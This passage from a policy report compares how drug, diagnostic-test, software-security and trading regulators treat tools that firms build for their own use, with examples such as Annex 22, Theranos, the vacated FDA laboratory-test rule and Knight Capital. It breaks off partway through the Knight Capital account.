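Whether the FDA's draft covers a model depends on its use, not the type of technology. A generative model is covered if its output supports a regulatory decision, whereas American bank supervisors excluded generative AI from SR 26-2 whatever the bank used it for. Being covered may not help companies much in practice because, as Franklin and colleagues note, the draft has no specific recommendations for large language models. Companies must also decide for themselves which uses only improve efficiency, though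 the FDA invites them to ask if they are unsure.

### Why discovery can be exempt

The FDA's draft does not explain why it leaves out discovery. The FDA's European counterpart, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), said in a 2024 reflection paper on AI that discovery is generally low-risk from a regulatory standpoint because a model that performs badly mostly harms the company that relies on it. But if the model's results become part of the evidence for a drug, the EMA expects the company to meet the standards for non-clinical work.

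The company loses money on a bad candidate, and patients never receive it, because a new molecule has to pass a long later checkpoint. In the United States it has four main parts:

- **Laboratory and animal studies.** If a company wants to rely on a safety study, the laboratory must follow a written plan, keep its raw data and have the work checked by a quality unit independent of the study's staff. FDA inspectors can visit.
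- **Permission to begin human trials.** The company sends the FDA its results and its trial plan, then waits 30 days. The FDA can put the trial on hold. A separate ethics board must also approve it.
- **The trials.** Phase 1 usually tests safety in a small group, Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works and for the right dose, and Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group.
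- **The approval review.** FDA scientists examine the evidence and decide whether the company may sell the drug.

A molecule goes through the same tests whether the company found it through a chemist's hunch, a lucky accident or a generative model. The laboratory rules, which date from the 1970s, exclude basic exploratory studies, so discovery was exempt long before companies used modern AI for it.

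Insilico Medicine, for example, used AI to design rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, and to choose the protein it blocks. The company then had to test the drug like any other. In a trial of 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result was encouraging, but the groups were small and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years. On 9 September 2026, Insilico announced that the first patient in a Phase 3 trial had taken the drug. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI, and the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

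Advance approval of Insilico's software would probably have added little. Even if a regulator had found the software's past suggestions excellent, it would not have known whether rentosertib helps people with scarred lungs. The trials test that directly, and they would reveal a mistake in the choice of protein as readily as one in the design of the molecule.

The checkpoint is imperfect, however, and its early stages put volunteers at risk. In March 2006, six healthy men in London received the first human doses of an antibody called TGN1412. All six became critically ill within hours but survived. Monkeys had tolerated doses hundreds of times larger. The EMA responded with guidance that advised companies to choose starting doses more cautiously and to leave time between dosing the first volunteers. This tightened the checkpoint and left discovery alone. That was sensible because the failure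 occurred in the step from animal to human testing, and a rule about how companies find molecules would not have prevented it.

The checkpoint also misses one kind of error. It tests only the molecules that companies put forward, so if a discovery model wrongly rejects a molecule that would have become a good medicine, no regulator finds out and patients go without the treatment. Regulators mostly leave this problem to companies, which have their own reasons to want a better model.

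The exemption is therefore well supported for drugs. It would be much harder to defend for a tool whose output goes straight to the person affected, such as a blood test that a hospital laboratory makes for its own patients.

### Harm that bypasses the drug

The trials and approval review that come later catch only harm caused by the drug itself, so they offer no protection against any harm a discovery tool could cause in another way.

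*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) describes the best-known demonstration of this problem. Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, normally used their model to look for medicines and avoid toxic molecules. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, they used it to look for toxic molecules instead. Within hours it generated tens of thousands of candidates, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them. They wrote that they had been naive about the possible misuse of their work.

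The demonstration is limited evidence of danger, because the model's predictions about the new molecules remain untested and making a highly toxic substance without killing oneself takes skill, equipment and materials. But it exposes a gap in the argument for the exemption even if chemical weapons are still hard to make. The later checkpoint is irrelevant to someone designing a poison, who would never apply to the FDA to test it on volunteers.

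Other laws do apply, but mostly later. For example, it is illegal to make or possess chemical weapons, but such laws generally apply to activities involving the substance itself. A company could create a file of toxic designs, copy it and have it stolen before anyone had made any of the chemicals.

Blaming the FDA's exclusion for this would be unfair. The FDA regulates medicines, and if it extended its draft guidance to discovery, companies would have to show that their models were good at finding drugs. A model could easily pass that test and be just as good at finding poisons. A rule against misuse would have to cover other things, such as who can use the model, what they ask it to do and how the company protects it from theft.

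We can therefore learn little from the drug industry's exemption about tools that can do damage during the research itself, which are the more important concern for AI developers.

### Factory software

Manufacturing has no comparable later check. The FDA approves a drug together with the way the company makes it, but for most drugs it does not examine each batch before sale. The company's quality unit decides whether to release each batch. If a faulty program lets weak or contaminated medicine through, patients may be the first to notice.

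Regulators have responded with rules for the software. Under American manufacturing rules, a company must check its automated equipment regularly, following a written programme. It must control who can use a computer to change the master production records, which are the approved instructions for making a drug. It must also check the accuracy of the data going into and out of the system, and keep backups. The rules apply to software that a company uses in production, even if the company wrote it. In its draft guidance, the FDA reminds manufacturers that the same rules apply to AI and that the quality unit remains responsible for the finished drug.

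The FDA enforced this in April 2026. Drapeau reports that a manufacturer used AI to write drug specifications and master production records, then put them into use without adequate review by its quality unit. The FDA sent the company a warning letter with a separate subsection on inappropriate use of AI. The rule it cited requires the quality unit to approve or reject such documents, whether a person or a machine wrote them.

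The case also shows the limits of the exclusion for drafting. Workers follow production records when they make the drug, so a wrong quantity in a record can become a wrong quantity in the tablet. A company might easily mistake writing these records for paperwork, and so for an operational efficiency. In this case, no one had done the human review that makes drafting harmless.

European rules cover more of how companies develop their software. Annex 11 of the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), whose current version dates from 2011, covers all computerized systems that manufacturers use in regulated work. A manufacturer must show that each application works properly and keep an up-to-date inventory of these systems, as regulators asked banks to do in SR 11-7. For custom-built systems, it must also have a process for assessing quality and performance at every stage of the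 system's life.

Under Annex 11, a manufacturer that uses an outside supplier for its systems must have a formal agreement setting out the supplier's responsibilities, and it should treat its own IT department the same way. This is nearly the opposite of an internal-use exemption. The rule apparently reflects a concern that colleagues can misunderstand who is responsible for a system as easily as outside suppliers can.

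### The draft European annex on AI

In July 2025, European regulators proposed a new annex for AI as part of the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*. The consultation also included a revision of Annex 11 that would strengthen requirements for supplier oversight, audit trails and security, according to GMP Publishing. Manufacturers that outsource work would have to retain regulatory accountability themselves, as PharmTech (2025) notes.

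The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicines inspectorates from many countries, worked on the draft *Annex 22* with the EMA's inspectors. The draft concerns AI models in critical uses, which have a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Manufacturers would need to have and review a model's documentation, whether they trained the model in-house or bought it.

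The draft permits critical uses only for models that are static, meaning they do not keep learning while in use, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. A model that detects cracks in tablets could qualify if the manufacturer has frozen it and it always gives the same result for the same photograph.

Even then, the manufacturer would have to test the model extensively and show that it performs at least as well as the process it replaces. If the manufacturer sets aside part of its data for the test, the model's developers should never have had access to that part, so that they can't fit the model to the test. Drapeau points out that a company cannot show that a model is as good as its human inspectors unless it knows how often they make mistakes, and most companies have never measured this.

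Under the draft, manufacturers should not use generative AI or large language models for critical tasks. They could use them for other work if qualified and trained staff were responsible for ensuring that the outputs were suitable. For example, a manufacturer might use a language model to draft a staff training timetable, but could not use it to decide whether a contaminated batch was safe to sell. The draft does not mention AI agents, though Drapeau points out that an agent built on a large language model would count as generative.

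Draft Annex 22 and SR 26-2 both put generative AI outside their scope, with opposite results. An American bank may choose its own controls for a generative model, whereas a European drug factory would be told not to use one for anything critical. "Out of scope" can therefore mean either that companies are free to use a technology or that they should not use it.

### How well human review works

The draft relies on human reviewers for other kinds of AI as well as generative AI. If a person makes the final decision with help from a model, the manufacturer may be able to test the model less, but it must train the person and monitor the consistency of their work. It might also need to have someone check every output.

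A case in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* shows why human oversight can fail. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance adviser, describes a European drug company that built its own AI tool to classify deviations from normal production procedures. The tool read a description of each incident, asked the employee a few questions and proposed a risk level. The quality team had to approve each proposal, and each one looked reasonable.

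A periodic review then compared several months of results from different factories. At one site, the tool had rated every deviation medium or low, although some should have been high. The company had trained it on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool gave lower ratings when it didn't find words such as "sterile". The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data it was not trained on.

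Bhandari does not name the company, and one adviser's account cannot show how common such failures are. But the mechanism is plausible and would affect careful reviewers too. A "medium" rating for a single incident may be believable. The suspicious fact was that the site never had a serious incident, which nobody could see from one form.

Bank supervisors would have recognized this as using a reasonable model for the wrong purpose. Draft Annex 22 would partly remedy the problem by requiring a manufacturer to define the model's intended use, divide the expected data into relevant subgroups and test the model on all of them. The draft gives geographical site as an example of a subgroup. If the company had listed the packaging site and tested the tool on incidents from there, it would probably have found the problem before relying on the tool. It could still have missed the problem if it had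 started using the tool there without revising the intended use.

### Will the bar on generative AI survive?

Manufacturers have good reasons to be wary of generative AI on a production line. They test software so that they can rely on it later, which works only if it stays sufficiently similar to the version they tested. Drapeau lists several ways a generative model from an outside vendor can undermine the test. The manufacturer may not know whether its test cases were in the training data. The vendor may change the model without the manufacturer noticing. The model can also give wrong answers in a confident tone, and its explanation of an answer may bear little relation to how it produced that answer.

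Some of these problems are smaller when a manufacturer trains the model itself, because it can keep its test cases out of the training data and freeze the finished model. This control gives no reason to drop the tests, and it doesn't solve the problems of false confidence and unreliable explanations.

Drapeau argues that variability should not disqualify an AI system, mainly because people vary too. Two inspectors may judge the same vial differently, and one inspector may judge it differently on different days. The industry deals with this by training people, checking their work and making a named person accountable. Drapeau proposes testing the person and the AI system together on a particular task, including whether the person notices deliberate errors such as an invented reference. This is better than asking staff to attend a course on AI risks, but the test may be hard to pass because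 someone reviewing a model's report often sees only a polished final version, whereas an inspector can watch a colleague work.

A rule could depend on what a model does instead of barring a type of model. The EMA's Brendan Cuddy told Cell & Gene (2026) that the drafting group would consider whether the text could move in this direction, with less attention to whether a model is deterministic and more to its impact on the product. This would be more consistent with the FDA's framework, in which risk depends on the model's influence and the consequences of a wrong decision. It would also be harder to enforce, because an inspector can usually establish whether a factory uses a language model but may have to argue with the company about whether a particular use is critical.

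The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026), and at a meeting in February 2026 industry associations asked to be allowed to use generative AI in critical work under a robust risk-based framework. The regulators at the meeting took no position.

The EMA then held a two-day workshop on the subject. Experts presented evidence in an open session on 30 June 2026, and the drafting group reviewed it in private on 1 July. The EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page lists the workshop questions. Several concerned guardrails (controls meant to prevent or contain a model's errors) and what evidence would show that they work. The EMA also asked whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI regardless of the guardrails and human oversight a company adds. Drapeau infers from the workshop that the regulators are seriously reconsidering the bar. This is a reasonable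 guess, but the questions are also consistent with keeping at least part of the bar.

Regulators have not yet adopted a final text. In February, the EMA expected to publish one by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on 16 June give early 2027. Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft on 4 November. Annex 11 already applies to any AI model that a European factory uses in regulated production, including one the company wrote itself.

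## Diagnostic tests made and used in one laboratory

A diagnostic test has no later checkpoint comparable to a drug's clinical trials. A laboratory runs the test, a doctor reads the result, and the patient may start chemotherapy or go home reassured. Yet for almost fifty years American laboratories have designed their own tests and used most of them on patients without FDA approval, although the FDA reviews many of the tests that companies sell as kits.

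The FDA defines a laboratory-developed test as one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses for patient care. The laboratory must also hold a federal certificate and meet the standards for highly complex testing. The test's chemicals and instructions may be much the same as those in a commercial kit, and the main difference is that the laboratory doesn't package them and sell them to other laboratories.

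### Why the FDA left laboratories alone

In 1976 Congress gave the FDA broad powers over medical devices. The agency believed these powers covered laboratories' own tests, but it generally chose not to apply them to those tests. *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024), the FDA rule that tried to end this enforcement discretion, explains that the discretion developed as a matter of practice. Most laboratories did not have to register their tests with the FDA, report injuries to it, follow its manufacturing rules or wait for its approval.

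The exemption was reasonable at the time. Laboratories made their tests in small numbers for local patients, often to diagnose rare diseases. Expert staff did the work by hand, using ingredients that were already legal for clinical use. The doctor who interpreted the result usually worked in the same institution and was responsible for the patient, so a pathologist who saw something odd could ask about it in person.

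All of these reasons depended on what in-house tests happened to be like in 1976, not on who had made them. "Made and used in one laboratory" was a convenient shorthand for tests with those characteristics.

The shorthand stopped working when laboratories began to receive specimens from all over the country. By 2024, large corporations were marketing their tests nationwide and running them in very large volumes at a single site. Doctors used many of these tests, which relied on complex instruments and software, to diagnose cancer or choose a treatment. The tests still met the definition because one laboratory designed, made and used them, even if the patient's doctor was 2,000 miles away. The FDA also found firms claiming the exemption for tests that did not meet this definition.

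The FDA always made exceptions to its leniency. It expected laboratories to follow the rules for tests that screen blood donors, tests used in declared emergencies, and tests that consumers order without a doctor's involvement. It proposed narrowing the exemption further in a 2014 draft plan, but shelved the plan after the 2016 presidential election.

### Theranos

The best-known firm to rely on in-house status was Theranos, a Californian company that said it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. From 2013, it collected blood from customers at Walgreens pharmacies and sent it to its own laboratories. Theranos did not sell its analyser, the Edison, to other laboratories, so it could present its tests as laboratory-developed and use them on patients before the FDA reviewed them. The FDA cleared only one of them, a herpes test, in July 2015.

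The Edison was unreliable, and Theranos ran most of its tests on other companies' machines, some of which it had modified. *The Wall Street Journal* exposed the problems in October 2015. Federal inspectors found laboratory deficiencies that put patients in immediate jeopardy, and in 2016 the company voided two years of Edison results. In 2022, a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

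Both sides of the argument over laboratory-developed tests can cite Theranos. If the company had needed FDA approval before testing patients, it would have had to produce evidence that the Edison worked. But a company willing to deceive its investors might also have deceived the FDA, and inspectors were able to act against it under existing laboratory law, though only after it had been testing the public for about two years. Because the case involved fraud, it is also weak evidence of how honest laboratories perform.

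### How good are the other tests?

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) set federal standards for laboratories, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) administers the law. CMS inspectors focus more on how a laboratory operates, including its staff and quality control, than on the design of each test. They do not review whether a test's result provides useful information about a patient's health.

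New York State does examine individual tests, and its records are among the FDA's best evidence. More than half of laboratories' applications had design flaws, inadequate data or faulty processes that prevented the state from approving them as first submitted. The FDA is also aware that some laboratories use one version of a test on specimens from New York and another on specimens from elsewhere.

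Direct comparisons with approved tests are rare. In one that the FDA cites, only 7 of 19 laboratories correctly reported every genetic variant in the samples. Critics who reanalysed the data counted 8. In both analyses, the laboratories' tests were less accurate than the FDA-authorized one.

The FDA also had no complete list of the tests in use, which made it harder to fix known problems. Several manufacturers had reported that high doses of biotin, a vitamin supplement, could cause certain tests to give wrong results. The companies redesigned the affected tests that were listed in the FDA's database. Laboratories' own tests were not in the database, so the FDA could not tell which of them had the same fault. American bank supervisors had tried to prevent a similar gap by asking banks to keep an inventory of their models.

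Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that some of the faulty tests the FDA cited had gone to the agency for review and then failed or been revised. The criticism is fair if the FDA meant to show that those tests had harmed patients. A test that works can also fail review because its application has incomplete data. But outside New York, the exemption let other laboratories use tests with similar flaws without submitting them to anyone for review.

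The laboratories' strongest evidence concerns patients' access to tests. The FDA estimated that preparing one application would cost about $250,000 to $4.5 million. A hospital that tests 40 children a year for a rare genetic disease could never recover that, and would probably stop offering the test. The FDA already had a special route for rare conditions, but it was limited to tests for no more than 8,000 people a year nationwide, and developers had used it for only six diagnostic products in more than 30 years.

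Speed is another advantage of in-house tests. A hospital can develop one that gives an answer in hours when the approved test takes days. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, laboratories had to wait for emergency authorization from the FDA while the government's own test kits were faulty. On 29 February 2020, after the virus had spread largely unseen for weeks, the FDA let qualified laboratories start testing before they received authorization. However, the FDA later found that many laboratories developing COVID-19 tests did not know how to validate them properly.

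Hospital laboratories also told the FDA that they receive quick feedback. One laboratory director reported three to ten questions a week from doctors, which often meant that a result did not fit the patient. Another had seen distant commercial laboratories keep offering a test without learning that its results were inconsistent. This is good evidence for exempting some hospital tests, but against giving a national laboratory company the same exemption.

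### The 2024 rule

On 6 May 2024, the FDA published a rule that added ten words to its definition of diagnostic products: "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". FDA commissioner Robert Califf said the agency could not stand by while Americans relied on tests "without assurance that they work," according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA finalizes rule to bring lab-developed tests into the regulatory fold*.

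The agency planned to end its general leniency in five stages:

1. From May 2025, laboratories would report injuries and malfunctions, notify the FDA of certain corrections and keep files of complaints.
2. From May 2026, they would register their tests, meet labelling standards and follow the rules for studies of experimental tests.
3. From May 2027, they would follow the remaining rules on quality in design and manufacture.
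4. From November 2027, they would need FDA review for high-risk tests.
5. From May 2028, they would need it for other tests that require review.

The FDA estimated that the rule would bring benefits of about $3.5 billion a year, mainly from fewer harmful misdiagnoses, at a cost of $1.3 billion. But by the FDA's own figures, benefits could be as low as $1 billion and costs as high as $3.6 billion, so the costs could exceed the benefits.

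After receiving more than 6,500 public comments, the agency made large concessions. It generally would not require review of tests already on the market unless laboratories changed them significantly, for example by adding AI to their algorithms. It also waived review for tests that New York had approved, and for tests that a hospital system's laboratory made for its own patients when no authorized test met their needs. Citeline's *It's Official* reported that the exemption for existing tests was broader than expected.

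The FDA explained that patients, doctors and laboratories had come to rely on the existing tests. Some patients needed the same test repeatedly so that doctors could compare the results, and small laboratories might close if they had to seek approval for every test they offered. The agency left thousands of tests unreviewed, including some that were probably inaccurate, because removing the good ones with the bad could hurt more people. Requiring review would have been much easier in 1976, when fewer people relied on such tests.

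### The court's judgment

The American Clinical Laboratory Association and the Association for Molecular Pathology sued. On 31 March 2025, weeks before the first stage was due to begin, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas struck down the whole rule.

Jordan's main reason was that a laboratory-developed test is not a "device". The 1976 law uses this word for things such as instruments, machines and reagents, and Jordan took it to mean physical products. A laboratory uses such products to perform a test, but the test itself is a professional service. Similarly, a surgeon who develops a new operation using an approved scalpel has not manufactured a device.

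Jordan also noted that Congress wrote a separate law for laboratories in 1988 and gave the main role to the agency that is now CMS, which would have been an odd choice if the FDA already had authority over laboratories' tests. Arnold & Porter's *LDTs Are Not Devices Under the FDCA* (2025) describes the judgment as among the first on FDA rules since *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judges' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

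The FDA's long silence made its position harder to defend. According to AAB, an association of laboratory professionals, a coalition of laboratory groups told the court it was implausible that the entire industry had been flagrantly breaking federal law for decades. The FDA had come close to claiming that the industry had done so, since it maintained in the 2024 rule that its leniency had never made non-compliant tests legal.

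Jordan's reading is simple, but it makes patients' protection depend on how a test is supplied. The FDA can review a set of chemicals and instructions that a company sells to 50 laboratories, but not a single laboratory's use of a similar set on specimens from the same 50 places, even though the risk to patients is much the same.

Under Jordan's reading, what the FDA had treated as enforcement discretion was really a scope gap, which only Congress could close.

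The FDA did not appeal, as AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025) notes, so no higher court considered the question. On 19 September 2025 the agency deleted the ten words. Its *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) called this step "ministerial", meaning that it only carried out the court's order. The FDA still estimated that the public would lose about $3.7 billion a year in benefits and save $1.4 billion in costs, though it noted that the ranges overlapped and left out any effect on innovation.

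The VALID Act, a bill in Congress, could have settled the matter by putting commercial kits and laboratories' tests under one new system. Citeline reported that every witness at a House hearing preferred the bill's flexibility to the FDA's proposal. Congress had not passed the bill by the time of the judgment.

A regulator could make the same mistake with AI developers' in-house models. If it claims authority over them but doesn't use it for years, companies will build their operations around the models. Enforcement may then be costly, and the regulator's authority may be in doubt.

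### Europe's conditional exemption

The EU also lets health institutions make their own tests, with conditions. Its 2017 regulation on diagnostic tests treats an in-house test as put into service when the institution uses it, so the regulation would apply in full if Article 5(5) did not make an explicit exception.

The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023), which representatives of the member states wrote, explains the conditions:

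- The institution must not transfer the test to another legal entity. Several hospitals can share a test if they all belong to the same entity.
- The test must meet the relevant safety and performance requirements for commercial tests.
- The institution must make and use the test under a suitable quality management system, and its laboratory must comply with the international standard ISO 15189 or national rules.
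- It must justify in writing why no equivalent test on the market meets its patients' needs well enough.
- It must give regulators information about the test if they ask, including the reasons for making it.
- It must publish a declaration that identifies the test and explains any safety or performance requirement that the test does not fully meet.
- For the highest-risk tests, it must document the design, manufacture and performance in detail, and ensure that staff follow this documentation. Member states can extend this duty to other tests.
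- It must review its experience with the test and correct any problems.
- It must not make the test on an industrial scale.

An institution that meets these conditions avoids most of the regulation, including advance review by an outside body. If it breaks them, it loses the exemption. European regulators can therefore act against one careless laboratory without ending the exemption for the others, and the public declarations help them learn which tests exist. Member states can also restrict particular types of in-house test.

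A hospital must justify not using a marketed test, which ties the exemption to a medical need. For example, a commercial test may measure the hormone oestradiol well enough in healthy women, but not in breast cancer patients whose treatment lowers it to very small amounts. The hospital may then make a more sensitive test, but it may not make one purely to save money. It must also keep watching the market, and should begin switching if an equivalent commercial test later proves good enough.

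This could discourage hospitals from improving on commercial tests, and it leaves the first judgment to the institution that wants to keep its own test. But it gives companies a reason to develop a commercial test and put it through review, because hospitals with equivalent tests would become potential customers.

The ban on industrial-scale manufacturing is less precise because the regulation does not define the term. The Medical Device Coordination Group advises looking at production volume, commercial aspects and the manufacturing process, and says an institution should not make more than it expects to need. Swissmedic's *In-house medical devices (according to MedDO)* interprets the similar Swiss rule by comparing production with the institution's own demand.

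Neither reading sets a firm limit on the number of patients. The Medical Device Coordination Group says that analysing a large number of specimens does not automatically make a test industrial. Institutions may send specimens to one another, but not transfer the test itself. A European laboratory that meets the other conditions could therefore serve patients far away, much as American laboratories came to do.

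Europe also started with fewer conditions. A 1998 directive exempted in-house tests with little more than limits on where institutions could use them and a ban on transferring them. Under the current rules, the ban on transfer and the safety requirements took effect in May 2022, and most of the other conditions in May 2024. The EU postponed the duty to justify not using a marketed test until 2028, and then until 31 December 2030, thirteen years after adopting it. This condition is the most likely to make hospitals give up tests they already use.

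## Software a firm writes for itself: security law and trading rules

A European hospital must meet a list of conditions before it can use its own diagnostic test without outside review. But the EU's main law on software security imposes no requirements on most software that companies write for their own use, because it applies only to products on the market. Rules on automated trading, by contrast, apply to firms whose software sends orders to a market, whether or not the software is ever sold.

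### What the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software products and any remote data processing they need to work. The act covers a product if someone makes it available on the market and its expected use includes a direct or indirect connection to a device or network.

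The connection condition excludes very little modern software. According to the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), even an offline text editor has an indirect connection, because it runs on an operating system that goes online. A dishwasher that cannot connect to anything is outside the act.

The market condition matters much more for in-house tools. As in machinery law, it requires commercial supply, whether paid or free. Machinery law also applies when a machine is first used, but the Cyber Resilience Act has no such second trigger, and the FAQs state that products made for the maker's own use are outside its scope. Their example is a manufacturer's in-house development tools, which stay outside the act unless the manufacturer also puts them on the market as separate products. The law firm CMS, in *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*, gives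 the same advice about software that a company's IT team writes for internal use only.

This exemption is a scope gap, but the drafters had at least considered own use. According to one of the act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its rules, software does not count as available on the market if a public body develops or modifies it exclusively for its own use. The recital does not mention companies, but this is a weak reason to think the act covers their own software, because a company that keeps its software to itself has not supplied it to anyone. However, the FAQs are not the Commission's official position, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

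The exemption is valuable because the act demands a lot from manufacturers. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Stanislavova, 2026), they will have to sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide free security updates for at least five years in most cases. Manufacturers can assess most products themselves, but an independent body must check higher-risk ones such as firewalls. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

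### Software that stays on the maker's servers

The act does cover some software that its maker never distributes. If a phone app cannot work without a database on the manufacturer's servers, the software that provides the database is part of the product, and the manufacturer must secure both. The drafters wanted the whole product to be secure wherever the processing happens. The act generally does not cover a service that customers use only through a web browser, though a separate EU directive on network security applies to larger cloud providers.

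The Commission published longer guidance on these questions in July 2026. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that, under this guidance, systems for the manufacturer's own operations are not part of the product. Examples include personnel systems, customer records, the automated pipelines that build and test the company's software, and the infrastructure that distributes security updates.

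The act could therefore cover an AI developer's model in one use but not in another. If the developer sells a phone app that depends on a model running on its servers, the software that runs the model there would probably count as part of the app. The act would not cover its engineers' use of the same model to write code.

The exclusion of build pipelines is the hardest to defend on security grounds, because a compromised pipeline can compromise every product it builds. In 2020, the American company SolarWinds discovered that attackers had entered its build system, an internal tool it had no intention of selling, and used it to add a hidden way into its network-management software. SolarWinds had already sent the altered software to its customers as a routine update, and up to 18,000 of them had installed it.

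The Cyber Resilience Act would address such a case through the finished product, which the manufacturer must design, develop and produce securely. That duty would lead a careful manufacturer to protect its pipeline, but the act regulates the pipeline only indirectly, whereas regulators of aircraft and car software have rules for the tools themselves.

### When the duties begin

The act entered into force in December 2024, and its duties start in stages. Since 11 June 2026, member states have been designating the authorities that will approve the independent checking bodies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

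The main date has held so far, though a delay would not be surprising, since the EU has twice postponed a condition for in-house diagnostic tests. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* repeated the date in July 2026, and Stanislavova still gave it in December. The technical standards that would help manufacturers comply are running later, with the last due on 30 October 2027, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*. That would leave manufacturers six weeks before the main date.

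Software on sale before December 2027 is exempt from the main requirements unless the manufacturer substantially modifies it after that date, but the reporting duty already covers it. That duty doesn't apply to in-house tools. For example, a company might sell one password manager and write a different one for its own staff. It has 24 hours to warn the authorities if attackers exploit a flaw in the product it sells, but the act requires no report if they exploit a flaw in the staff version, even if the stolen passwords open systems that hold customers' data. Privacy law might require a report, but for the loss of personal data rather than for the flaw.

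The rules on when development becomes supply are also fairly generous to developers. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) treats unfinished code that a company shares for testing or review during development as not yet on the market. Companies may also release unfinished versions to the public for a limited testing period if they clearly label them as non-compliant.

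### The market access rule

Bank supervisors' guidance on models also starts from how the models are used, but unlike the main American rule on automated trading, it is not binding. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted the trading rule, known as the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), in November 2010.

The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* applies to brokers and dealers with market access, which it defines mainly as the ability to trade on an exchange or a private trading venue as a member or subscriber. These firms must have controls that block certain orders before they reach the market, including orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they repeat earlier ones. Each firm must keep a written description of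 its controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

The timing of the check matters because software can trade much faster than people can react. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) describes a hypothetical faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff took two minutes to notice, the program would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

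Before 2010, some brokers let customers trade directly under the broker's identity without any checks, a practice known as "naked" access. Some relied on customers' assurances that they had suitable controls. The rule ended this by requiring brokers to manage the controls themselves, with limited exceptions.

Regulators also supervise the people who write the software. FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, links from its *Market Access Rule* page to a requirement that staff who design or significantly modify trading algorithms register with it. A programmer at a trading firm may therefore need to register to work on a program that customers never see.

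### Rules for exchanges and for European trading firms

The SEC adopted Regulation SCI (for "systems compliance and integrity") in 2014. It covers exchanges, clearing agencies, large private trading venues and a few similar bodies. They must have written policies for testing their important systems and keeping them secure, reliable and able to handle heavy traffic. They must notify the SEC immediately of any serious failure or intrusion and follow up in writing within 24 hours. They must also have objective reviewers examine the systems each year, and must send the reviewers' report to the SEC.

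An exchange that writes its own matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers, has the same duties as one that buys it from a vendor. The SEC made one concession to internal work when it left systems still in development or testing, which its 2013 proposal had included, out of the final regulation. This is reasonable for an exchange, because its unfinished software cannot trade until someone connects it to the market.

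Regulation SCI does not cover ordinary brokers. The SEC proposed in 2023 to extend it to the largest ones, but withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

European rules are more specific about how firms should build and run trading software. The EU's technical standard on algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, has applied since January 2018 to investment firms that let computer programs decide the details of their orders. It covers trading with the firm's own money as well as its customers'. Its main requirements follow the life of a program:

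- **Testing before use.** The firm must test a new or substantially updated algorithm in an environment separate from live trading, and a person designated by senior management must authorize its release. The firm then introduces it cautiously, with limits on matters such as the number of markets and the value of its orders.
- **Pre-trade limits.** The firm must automatically block or cancel orders outside set price ranges, cap the value and volume of each order, and limit how many messages it sends to a trading venue. It must also limit how many times a strategy can run before a person re-enables it.
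- **A means to cancel everything.** In an emergency, the firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at every venue immediately. The standard calls this "kill functionality".
- **Yearly self-assessment.** The firm must review its algorithms, controls and governance each year. Its risk staff write a validation report, which internal auditors examine if the firm has them, and senior management must approve it.

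These requirements have no exemption for trading software that a firm writes itself, and the firm remains fully responsible for meeting them if it buys the software or outsources the work.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The market access rule had been in force for about a year when an American broker, Knight Capital, lost more than $460 million in under an hour. Knight accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened in detail, and Knight settled without admitting or denying its findings.

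The fault was in SMARS, Knight's automated order router. The router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges and other venues. In 2003 Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers.

While Power Peg was in use, a counter stopped it from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After the change, Power Peg would no longer stop when the parent order was complete, but this caused no trouble as long as nothing activated it.

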